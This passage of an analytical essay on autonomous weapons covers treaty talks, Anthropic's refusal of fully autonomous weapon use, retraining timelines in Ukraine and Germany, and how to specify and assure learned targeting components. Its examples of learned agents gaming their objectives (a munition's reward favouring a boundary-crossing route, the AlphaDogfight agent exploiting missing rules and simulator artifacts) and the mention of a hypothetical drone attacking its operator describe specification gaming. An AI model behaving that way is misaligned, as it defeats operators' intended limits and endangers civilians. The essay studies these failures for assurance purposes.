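States have discussed such limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has spent several years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS).

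The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft of 18 December, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, States should also test the weapons, with realistic simulations of their operational environments, so that people understand what they can and can't do. States should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The ICRC sets no such threshold for changes that affect those functions.

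Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A munition that added pick-up trucks to its list of targets would clearly breach this provision. One that retrained its recogniser might not, because its mission would still be to attack armoured vehicles in the same square, even if it had begun to classify buses as armoured vehicles. The French committee's definition of full autonomy has the same gap. The draft's general prohibition could still apply if the commander could not anticipate the effects of the retraining.

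Negotiators changed the text considerably before adopting it. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair preferred "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He had also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing among other issues. The Pentagon's rule on when a modified weapon needs new senior approval depends on the word "substantially". However, "material" may not be any clearer when the change is a new set of weights.

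The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that the 128 parties agreed on the elements during the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the requirement for human control and judgment but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. This is a serious loss for weapons with learned behaviour, because whether a commander can foresee what a recogniser will do depends mostly on how its makers designed, trained and tested it.

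The ICRC was more positive about the draft that went into that session. In August the ICRC (2026) called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty, but asked states to add a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements, and it ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

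Accounts differ slightly on which states obstructed agreement. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a report in The Guardian, puts most of the blame on Russia and says the American delegates sought a compromise. It lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. This does not necessarily mean China wants a broad ban, because a protocol based on China's five characteristics would cover very few weapons.

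The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. ABC Color quotes the ICRC's warning that AI systems had shown in 2026 that they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

### A developer's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has refused to let the Pentagon use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its work for the Pentagon had excluded this use and mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the models available for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined in a public statement in February 2026. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but he considered today's most advanced AI systems too unreliable to run them and offered to work with the department on improving the systems.

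The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

The government's reply is less reassuring about weapons than it sounds. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. Still, a government can reasonably want officials who answer to the public, rather than a supplier, to make such decisions.

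Amodei's judgment doesn't easily apply to the invented munition. Anthropic makes large general-purpose models, while the munition carries a small recogniser trained for one task, which its makers can test much more thoroughly. His objection would also no longer hold once the models became reliable enough. The ICRC's objection to unpredictable weapons is similarly conditional, but its objection to machines that target people would remain even if those machines never made a mistake.

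### Soldiers and existing law

Opponents of a new ban reply that the law already demands care. Russia and the United States are among the states that consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Türkiye said at the close of the September session that references to human control and judgment set no new legal standard, according to the United Nations transcript. The ICRC's own reading gives this reply some force. If existing law already prohibits a weapon that is indiscriminate because it learns after launch, a treaty repeating the prohibition may seem to add little.

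In a submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC argues that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that binding rules would bring certainty. This argument is persuasive only if the new rules are more precise than existing law. If a treaty prohibited "material" changes to "mission parameters" without defining either term, states would disagree about what the treaty requires instead.

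There seems to be good reason to demand more foresight about a weapon than about a subordinate, because the law gives the subordinate duties of his own. Human soldiers are also hard to predict. A tired gunner may mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, and soldiers learn new habits in battle without anyone sending them back for qualification. But if the gunner sees children getting off the bus, he has to stop, whatever his commander expected. A munition has no such duty, so the commander who launches it has to make all the legal judgments beforehand.

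A harder objection is that excluding a weapon could cause more civilian deaths. Suppose that in trials human crews wrongly attack 5 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles they meet, and the munition with its frozen recogniser attacks 1. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon where that would reduce harm to civilians. By the same logic, the duty could sometimes require the autonomous one. A supporter of exclusion can answer that the comparison holds only in conditions like those of the trials. For a munition that retrains its recogniser in flight, the comparison can't be made at all, because the updated network has not been through trials.

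## How quickly must a weapon adapt in combat?

The choice between frozen models, frequent retraining and learning in flight depends on a model's useful life and its release time. *Useful life* is how long the model works acceptably against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. *Release time* is how long people take to label the data, train the model, test and approve it, and install it on the weapon. If a new camouflage cover defeats the munition's recogniser, a four-week wait for a new version is tolerable when the enemy keeps that cover for a year, but each new version arrives too late when the enemy changes covers every three weeks.

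### Comparing the two times

Let *U* be the useful life and *R* the release time, both counted from the day the makers stop collecting data. When the troops receive the model, the share of its useful life that remains is

(*U* − *R*) / *U*,

or zero if *R* is longer than *U*. Suppose the recogniser stays useful for six weeks and approval takes four, while training and installation take a negligible time. The troops get two useful weeks, a third of the total. Cutting approval to two weeks would double that.

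| Release time | Share left if useful life is 2 weeks | If it is 6 weeks | If it is 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 4 weeks | 0% | 33% | 69% |
| 8 weeks | 0% | 0% | 38% |

A recogniser's performance usually declines gradually, so someone has to choose the error rate at which it is no longer useful. The kind of error matters too. If the old model misses tanks under new cover, it wastes munitions, which a commander might accept for a month. But the commander should immediately stop using a model that has begun to label buses as tanks, even if a replacement is due soon.

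When the enemy's equipment changes gradually, the makers can avoid much of the delay by starting each version before the previous one expires. If they start one every week, each version reaches the troops when it is four weeks old and is replaced at five weeks, before it would expire at six. The troops always have a useful model, but the testers have to work on four versions at a time. If the enemy instead changes every cover overnight, the makers have no pictures of the new covers to train on until that day, so the troops wait four weeks however many versions were already under way.

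### The pace of change in Ukraine

Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and new defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, reports both estimates. If a model takes four weeks to release, it always arrives too late on a two-week cycle and keeps about two-thirds of its useful life on a three-month cycle.

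But these estimates cover all kinds of drones and counter-drone defences. A new radio frequency can defeat a jammer within days, while a tank looks much the same after three months unless someone covers it. A model that recognises armoured vehicles may therefore remain useful much longer than a radio link. There appears to be no public figure for how often Ukrainian makers retrain their recognition models, so using the drone cycle to estimate a model's useful life is guesswork.

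*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), which the French institute Ifri published with NATO support, identifies eight phases in the development of aerial drones over four years, an average of one every six months. It also concludes that electronic warfare equipment needs constant updates to keep pace with the enemy's navigation and communications. Updates could not counter every change. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which appeared in 2024, have no radio link to jam, so retraining a jammer would not have helped against them.

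Experts interviewed for the same study said that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The cause was interference rather than an outdated recogniser, but the drop shows how much accuracy a weapon with a fixed design can lose once an enemy learns to defeat it.

Russia's Shahed attack drones have changed in ways that would matter more to a recogniser. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), the transcript of an April discussion, Captain Max Maslii of the Ukrainian air force describes new surface materials and colours, extra antennas to resist jamming, and a much faster jet version. The drones also switched from flying low to flying high and then diving. A network trained on pictures of the early drones would have to recognise a different colour against a different background. Retraining could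 correct that, but the defenders would need a faster interceptor if the jet version outruns the current one.

### How data and new weapons reach Ukrainian units

Ukraine has shortened the part of the release time that comes before training. Its government runs the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where defence companies train and test models on material that service members collect. Companies must first pass a security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies were using the platform by June 2026. A related scheme, Avengers Labs, offers Ukrainian and foreign companies millions of labelled frames from combat sorties.

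Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, opened battlefield data in March 2026 to allies who want to train drone software. RBC-Ukraine quotes him as saying that the data are constantly updated and that companies can train models without direct access to sensitive databases. Britain signed its own agreement in August. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*, the data come from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

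These official figures cover the supply of data, but not the number of days between one drone filming a new vehicle and another drone carrying a model that recognises it. Labelled pictures can save weeks of preparation, but the model still has to pass its tests.

Ukrainian units often use a new weapon before it is approved, so they may start using it quickly even where the institutions above them are slow. Viktoriia Honcharuk of the Third Army Corps told the CSIS audience that soldiers first have to show results, then their commander lets the unit adopt the idea unofficially, and the ministry takes it up later. Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, who is responsible for air defence training in the same corps, gave an example. His side had already spent a year shooting down reconnaissance drones with interceptor drones when a senior officer asked at a meeting of air defence chiefs whether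 anyone believed that interceptors could also stop Shaheds. Only Vorobiov said yes.

Other accounts of Ukrainian speed concern whole products. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* quotes the researchers Elina Ribakova and Lucas Risinger as saying that a product can go from prototype to the front within weeks. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, claims that Ukrainian firms work on a weekly cycle, while European firms need three to five years to certify even minor upgrades. His company stands to gain from that comparison.

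Ukraine can tolerate fast releases partly because the learned components mostly do a narrow job. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people keep control of lethal decisions, while software typically steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often breaks the radio link. Defense One (2026) describes one such device, the TFL-1, which takes over after a person has selected the target. A bad update will often just make the drone lose the target, though it might lock on to a nearby vehicle. The invented munition chooses among all the vehicles in its square, so a bad update could endanger any of them. Ukrainian practice is therefore weak evidence that a week is long enough to approve a recogniser that selects targets by itself.

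Some of the Ukrainian devices have no learned model to retrain. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, basic systems follow a patch of contrast in the image, while advanced ones use machine learning to distinguish types of object. Engineers tune each device to a particular airframe, and crews can't swap devices in the field. If a new recogniser needs a more powerful processor, the time to release it must also cover making and fitting the new hardware.

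### What the performance figures measure

Vorobiov said that his corps had destroyed about 9,000 aerial targets in seven months, including about 700 Shaheds and similar drones. This is a serving officer's count, and it covers every method his units used. Defense One reports that about 90% of Russian drones and missiles were intercepted in one weekend's barrage, but that figure covers all of Ukraine's air defence. Neither figure shows how much learned software contributed.

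The Ukrainian ministry also reports that a company in the Brave1 programme has technology that can automate 95% of the interception process. This figure measures how much of the work needs no person, so a drone could reach it and still miss most of its targets. Volksstimme's *Deutsche Drohnenwaffe ist komplett* reports a claim by Andreas Seitz, who runs the German warhead maker TDW, that loitering munitions account for about 70% of all kills in Ukraine. Even if he is right, much of that success may be due to pilots and explosives.

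Kostiuk and colleagues describe more modest benefits. They find that AI mainly shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it, and reduces the pilot's workload in the most dangerous phase of the flight. Estimating a recogniser's useful life would require monthly results for one version against the same kinds of target, with results for a retrained version for comparison. No such data appear to be public.

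### Germany's loitering munitions

Germany has tried to buy quickly without giving up formal qualification. In April 2025 its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, announced two contracts for loitering munitions that combat troops would test early. Helsing confirmed in July that its HX-2 was one of the munitions and that a Bundeswehr technical centre was testing it (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*).

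The Jerusalem Post reports that the Virtus, made by the Berlin company Stark, failed in back-to-back live-fire trials that came to light in November 2025. The Virtus and the HX-2 both did better in December. DroneXL (2026), relaying anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, says that they outperformed the entry from Rheinmetall, the established German arms manufacturer, which couldn't produce a working demonstrator.

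On 25 February 2026 the parliamentary budget committee approved contracts worth €268 million each for Helsing and Stark. Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026) reports that options could add €1 billion to each contract if the weapons prove technologically mature and lawmakers agree. The government can cancel if a manufacturer fails qualification. Stark (2026) says it will deliver several thousand munitions within two years of successful qualification.

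Rheinmetall followed in April, under defence ministry terms that let the government withdraw if the company can't provide the required proof (*Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, 2026). The company expected to start qualification in the second quarter of 2026 and deliveries in the first half of 2027 (Taylor, *Loitering munition systems to be supplied to German military by Rheinmetall*, 2026).

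The Virtus and the HX-2 passed live-fire tests in the week of 9 November 2026. The tests checked whether the weapons hit their assigned targets and whether the warheads worked, according to the German procurement agency's *Loitering Munition* (2026). UA.News' *German attack drones pass live-fire tests* (2026) notes that the agency didn't disclose the number of launches or the success rates. Qualification of the complete systems was still going on almost 37 weeks after the committee approved the contracts, even though the Bundeswehr was running development, testing and preparation for use partly in parallel. In December 2025, Volksstimme quoted a Stark executive as saying that Ukraine was already using the Virtus.

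The 37 weeks are for qualifying an aircraft, a warhead, a radio link and the way they work together. Applying that figure to each retrained recogniser would make every entry in the table above zero, but it would be unfair, because a new set of weights shouldn't require detonating the warhead again. The German munitions also propose targets to an operator who decides whether to strike, so the Bundeswehr's qualification would not establish whether the recogniser could choose targets alone.

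The contracts' innovation clauses cover later versions. Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) reports that the ministry wants these clauses to keep the drones state of the art for years. Whether the clauses can work depends on how much testing a retrained recogniser will need under them, which does not seem to be public. For example, a manufacturer could be legally required to supply a new model every month but have to wait three months for approval.

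### Centaur on the Gripen E

In 2025 Saab, the Swedish aircraft manufacturer, flew a Gripen E fighter under the control of Centaur, a learned agent from Helsing. On three flights, beginning on 28 May, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight by radar and missile, and signalled to the pilot when to fire (Saab, 2025). Sweden's defence procurement agency commissioned the work.

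A safety pilot sat in the cockpit and could take back control at any time. Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, was among those who flew. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that on 3 June a second Gripen with a human pilot played the opponent, and the weapons were simulated. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator". According to Saab, Centaur flew in a real Gripen E from the start, so probably only the opponent was simulated on those two flights.

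Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning against copies of itself in a simulator. Helsing (2025) claims that the agent gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours of training. The whole project took just under six months, including defining the scenario, configuring the software interfaces, training and testing the agent, and getting it into the air. If a complete training run takes a day, training accounted for very little of the six months, even if the engineers repeated it many times.

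The companies' announcements don't give a time for retraining Centaur between flights, so the project doesn't show how fast a fighter could receive a corrected agent. According to Janes, Saab's wider aim is for its engineers to turn software around in days and weeks instead of months and years. The Gripen flights make that pace more plausible for a test aircraft with a pilot on board. Approval for combat might take much longer.

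France was moving more slowly. In January 2025 Bertrand Rondepierre, head of the defence ministry's AI agency, told members of parliament that he had asked French companies whether their air combat demonstrators could fly soon (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He mentioned obstacles from established practices, some of which he considered legitimate. He planned to test the algorithms in the air force's training simulators first and would not give a date for flight.

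### What separate flight software can save

Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, credited the six-month schedule to the aircraft's electronics. In *Saab, Helsing let Gripen fighter fly with AI in charge* (2025), he explains that the electronics separate hardware from software so that engineers can quickly add other companies' programs. Similarly, separating flight-critical software from tactical software can save much of the work of approving an update.

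Flight-critical software moves the control surfaces and keeps the aircraft within the speeds and loads it can survive. Tactical software decides where to fly and what to engage, and sends requests such as "turn left as hard as possible". The flight-critical software carries out a request only as far as its limits allow. This works only if a fault in the tactical software cannot overwrite the flight-critical software's memory or take its processing time. Engineers can separate the two programs by running them on different computers or by strictly partitioning one.

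If testers have shown that this barrier holds, their earlier evidence about flight control still applies when a new tactical agent is installed. They still have to test the agent and the messages it sends. Suppose a complete retest takes ten weeks, eight for flight control and two for tactics. An agent that stays useful for six weeks would be obsolete before the complete retest ended. With separate software, it could be ready in two weeks, leaving four weeks of useful life.

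Separating the recogniser from the flight software shortens only the tests of safe flight. If the recogniser mistakes a bus for a tank, the flight software receives an acceptable request to dive, and the munition remains stable and within its flight limits as it dives into the bus. Separation therefore does not shorten the tests that matter most for the use of force, unless people skip them because the update seems minor.

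The Gripen flights had the same limitation. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing's AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Saab tested Centaur with changing mission parameters and without essential data, which are useful tests of how it fights. But the engineers had arranged which aircraft would play the enemy, so Centaur didn't have to tell an enemy from an airliner, and a person decided whether to fire a simulated missile. Rondepierre told the French parliament that AI changes the kind of proof legal weapons reviews need but doesn't call the reviews themselves into question.

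### Which weapons would have to learn in flight

A loitering munition spends very little time in the air. Stark gives the Virtus an endurance of up to 90 minutes. If the enemy makes one relevant change every two weeks, at a random moment, the chance that it falls within a particular 90-minute flight is

90 / (14 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.4%.

In more than 99% of cases, the enemy makes the change before launch or after impact. If the change came before launch, a fast enough release could have put a better recogniser on board from the start. The first munitions to meet a new cover will still fail, but a munition explodes on its first attack, so it has little chance to learn from it. Faster reports from the front and faster releases would help later munitions.

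Jamming doesn't change this conclusion, although people often cite it as a reason for weapons to adapt on their own. Rondepierre argued that when jamming cuts the link and command can't approve a strike at the last moment, command must set the framework for use and the weapon's behaviour beforehand. That supports letting a weapon act without a radio link, which a frozen model can do. The makers can install a new version on the next munition while it is still on the ground.

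Air combat falls between the two. An opponent may change tactics several times in a minute, but an agent with frozen weights can respond to each move, because the moves are inputs to the network. It needs new weights only if the opponent does something its training did not prepare it for. The pilot can then take over or break off, and engineers can retrain the agent after landing. An uncrewed fighter would have to break off by itself, which it could do only if it detected that it was losing.

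The case for learning during a mission is strongest when the enemy can adapt within the mission and a failure would lose more than a cheap munition. A crewed aircraft facing a radar that changes its signal in seconds meets both conditions, as the work on adaptive electronic warfare assumes. The enemy could also adapt during a long mission, but much more slowly. If an uncrewed boat patrols for eight weeks out of contact with shore and its recognition model stays useful for six, it will spend the last two weeks with an outdated model and no way to receive an update. Its commander could let the model learn at sea, but could also shorten the patrol to six weeks or order the boat to observe without attacking once the model is out of date.

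## Can the framework for use be written as a testable specification?

Testers can check a new model only against written limits. A limit is testable if two inspectors with the same measurements from a trial would agree on whether the weapon had kept to it. Command's framework for the hypothetical munition lets it attack only armoured vehicles, inside a 10 km square, for 30 minutes, and requires it to abort if civilians come into view. Some of these clauses are testable almost as they stand, but others become testable only when engineers replace them with slightly different ones.

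### The munition's framework, clause by clause

The time limit is the simplest part of the framework to specify. It is unambiguous once the specification states which event starts the clock and whether a dive that begins at 29 minutes 55 seconds may finish.

The area limit should apply to the predicted point of impact, because a munition inside the square could dive at a vehicle outside it. The limit must also allow for error in the munition's measured position. If jamming forces the munition to navigate by its own motion sensors, and its position estimate could drift by 600 metres in half an hour, the makers can move the boundary inwards by 600 metres on every side. This keeps the limit exact but shrinks the usable area from 100 to about 77 square kilometres.

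No comparable measurement exists for "armoured vehicle", because a camera can't measure the thickness of steel plate. The makers have to specify the term with pictures that people have labelled and a permitted error rate, and say what the rate counts. Suppose the recogniser wrongly labels a bus as armoured in 1% of frames, and the munition attacks only if at least 8 out of 10 frames are labelled armoured. If errors in different frames were independent, the munition would practically never attack a bus. If the errors all came from a few odd-looking buses that the recogniser mislabelled in every frame, the munition would attack 1 bus in 100. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are probably closer to the second case, so the specification should limit errors per vehicle.

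The clause on civilians has the same difficulty, and whether someone is a civilian is also a legal question that depends partly on what the person is doing. Appearance can mislead, since a farmer may carry a rifle and a soldier may wear a tracksuit. The makers could substitute "any person on foot within 100 metres of the vehicle", which testers can check against labelled pictures. But a munition that followed this rule perfectly would ignore a family in a nearby house and abort whenever it detected enemy infantry within that distance.

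Proportionality applies even if command leaves it out of the framework, but there is no agreed test for when the expected harm to civilians is "excessive". A test would need cases with known correct answers, and experienced commanders can disagree about hard cases. The advantage of destroying a tank also depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as where its brigade is heading. Engineers could train a network on commanders' past decisions and measure how often it agreed with them, but this would only show that it imitates those commanders, not that it judges correctly.

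These differences suggest three classes of limit.

| Class of limit | Examples for the munition | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The clock; the predicted point of impact | Whether the program applies the rule correctly, allowing for measurement error |
| Statistical | "Armoured vehicle"; people in view | The error rate on labelled examples from stated conditions |
| Reserved to people | Whether civilian harm would be excessive; whether to add a new kind of target | Who decided, when, and with what information |

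Command can rewrite a limit that requires judgement as one that the munition can compute. For example, an officer could judge proportionality before launch and express the result as "no strike within 300 metres of any building on the map". This rule would exclude some lawful targets, and it might not protect a new refugee camp that is missing from the map.

Even a purely statistical limit depends on a judgement reserved to people, because someone has to choose the permitted rate. Suppose the specification allows the recogniser to mislabel one civilian vehicle in 1,000, and the munition scans 200 of them during its mission. If the errors are independent, the chance that it labels at least one as armoured is

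1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Testers can use the trials to establish whether the recogniser meets the limit of one in 1,000, but not whether an 18% chance is acceptable.

### Data and reward as a specification

When a limit is statistical, labelled pictures take the place of the detailed written requirements used for ordinary software. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats data as an encoding of a component's specification. The UK Ministry of Defence has built this idea into its directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It requires developers who can't break a requirement down into detailed software requirements to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet that requirement's intent.

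A gap in the training data can therefore affect how the weapon behaves. If all the pictures of armoured vehicles came from one muddy exercise, while the lorries were photographed on clean roads, the network could reduce its training errors by treating mud as a sign of armour. Nobody wrote "attack muddy vehicles", but the pictures are consistent with that rule, and a test set from the same exercise wouldn't expose it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI can rely on different features of the data than a person would, so developers need to validate synthetic pictures on the features the model uses as well as those a person would notice.

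Simulated data can leave out things that people take for granted. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), a paper on what the American military should ask of its suppliers, names unrealistic background noise in synthetic data as a main cause of poor performance in use. Rounding the training data can also harm performance. If the data record every altitude above some threshold as "high", the model can't learn to treat an aircraft just above the threshold differently from one several kilometres higher.

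In reinforcement learning, the reward takes over this role. The munition's designers gave 1 point for reaching a vehicle and took away 10 for leaving the square. Suppose route A stays well inside the square and reaches the vehicle 40% of the time. Route B runs along the boundary and reaches it 95% of the time, with a 5% chance of crossing the line. Their average scores are

A: 0.40 × 1 = 0.40

B: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

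Training will favour B. Command prohibited leaving the square, but the designers encoded the prohibition as a penalty, and B's gains outweigh it. With a penalty of 100, B would score much worse, though a route with a 0.1% chance of crossing the line could still score highest. The reward also contains no term for people standing near the vehicle, so training would not teach the munition to avoid them.

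### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A contest in August 2020 shows what a learned agent can do when a rule is left out. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), an F-16 agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the agents of seven other companies in simulated dogfights and then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

Heron trained the agent by reinforcement learning. *AI Versus Ace* puts the agent's experience at 4 billion dogfights, or about 12 years of combat. At that rate each fight would last only about a tenth of a second, so 4 billion is probably the number of simulation steps.

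The agent usually opened by turning straight towards its opponent, firing as the two aircraft closed, and veering away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots normally may not attack head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents and is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine.

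The simulation didn't include that safety distance (Aviation Week, *DARPA*), so the agent broke no rule that its designers had given it. It also had perfect information about the position and motion of both aircraft, which let it exploit very precise control. In place of a gun, the organisers counted damage whenever an aircraft held its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. The cone is only about 50 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. Aviation Today (2020) reports that Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force weapons school who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but cautioned that no one has perfect information in a real theatre of war.

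DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, called the trials a phenomenal success, but in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he suggests that the agent may have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. If so, the simulator's errors had also become part of the specification.

Whether the head-on attack was a fault depends on what command wanted, and the reward didn't specify that. An air force might accept such a pass from an uncrewed aircraft, and one reason to use learning is to find tactics that humans avoid. A minimum distance would have been easy to add, because the simulator could check it from the two aircraft's positions. The hard part was noticing that the simulation needed one. Learned agents now fly real aircraft, so a missing rule of this kind could cause a collision.

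The better-known 2023 story about an American drone that attacked its own operator to keep scoring points was only a thought experiment.

### The operating domain

One way to find missing requirements is to list every condition in which the weapon is supposed to work. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. For the munition, they would include altitude, weather, light, terrain, types of vehicle and the ways an enemy might hide them. The UK Ministry of Defence uses "approved domain" to mean the environment in which the developers have shown that performance is acceptable.

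The framework for use sets out where command allows the munition to attack, while the domain covers the conditions in which there is evidence that it attacks the right things. If every trial took place in summer, a mission over snow would be a mistake even if it were lawful. JSP 936 requires testers to examine a system across its domain, at the boundaries and in realistic extreme cases, and to demonstrate that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. It also requires the operating environment to be monitored during use.

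Specifying the domain works best for natural conditions such as fog, which don't change in response to what was tested. An enemy who learns that the domain excludes burning tyres has a reason to burn some. Paterson and colleagues also describe the completeness of a domain as a subject of ongoing research, even for cars on public roads.

### AMLAS, from hazard to evidence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for linking a safety requirement to evidence about a trained component. Researchers at the University of York first published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context. Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a car that must recognise stop signs.

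In scoping, engineers begin with a hazard, such as a car driving through a junction, and derive requirements that don't mention machine learning. The car must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of frames when one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Engineers get these numbers from braking distances, the camera's frame rate and a comparison with a careful human driver. For the munition, they have no equivalent of braking distance from which to derive an acceptable number of buses.

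The engineers turn these needs into requirements for the model, stated as quantities they can measure on a network. In the example, mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, must be at least 0.90. The model must maintain that score across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Adding ten kinds of vehicle and three kinds of camouflage, as a weapon might need, would give 51,840.

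A combined score, like the overall error rate of a retrained recogniser, could hide an increase in buses labelled as tanks. The York method requires engineers to show that the score still satisfies each of the original requirements. For the munition, it would be safer to set a separate limit for each kind of error.

The engineers then specify data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. If their pictures came from Germany, they might remove signs that don't exist on British roads. They might also add synthetic pictures of heavy rain if they have too few. To correct an imbalance, they merge several rare wildlife warning signs into one class, which is harmless for a car that only has to recognise stop signs. If the munition's makers merged rare armoured ambulances with other armoured vehicles for the same reason, they would remove a distinction that the law requires.

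During the learning stage, developers train many candidate models and log the reason for each choice of structure and settings. Several candidates may meet every requirement, and someone then has to choose, for example, between one that misses more signs and one that reports more signs that aren't there. Anyone reading the log can at least see who made that choice and why.

During verification, a team independent of the developers tests the chosen model on data the developers haven't used. The team should gather this data with what Paterson and colleagues call "an adversarial mindset", and should include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk, more often than they occur naturally.

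During deployment, the engineers install the model on the real equipment and repeat the verification there. They also record their assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and plan how to notice when an assumption stops being true.

At each stage the engineers fill in a template argument. The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. Narrower claims support it, such as that the data cover the specified weather, and each needs a document or test result as evidence. An inspector still can't trace "armoured vehicle" to particular model weights, but can find any claim that lacks evidence. This recovers some of the traceability that is lost when people stop writing the rules by hand.

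However, the top claim depends on an explicit assumption that someone has already identified the right safety requirements. For a weapon, what those requirements should be is a large part of the dispute. Developers could produce excellent evidence at all six stages that a system meets a limit of one mislabelled civilian vehicle in 1,000, and that limit could still be far too high.

AMLAS also covers less than its name suggests. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for off-line supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and leave its extension to reinforcement learning for future work. Other researchers have applied it to a reinforcement learning system that recommends fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, but they found it difficult to decide what counted as unsafe treatment. Such case studies suggest that engineers can use the method, but don't yet show that it reduces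 accidents. The York team is still evaluating how effective it is.

Military engineers have started to adopt AMLAS. In an April 2026 talk, *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales, proposed using it for naval cameras and tightening the assurance as people hand over more control. The Department of Defense's (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends structured assurance arguments but doesn't tie them to AMLAS.

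### What official rules demand

In guideline G20, the French committee asks for guidance to be kept up to date but doesn't say which guidance. British, Japanese and American documents give a better idea of what officials ask for.

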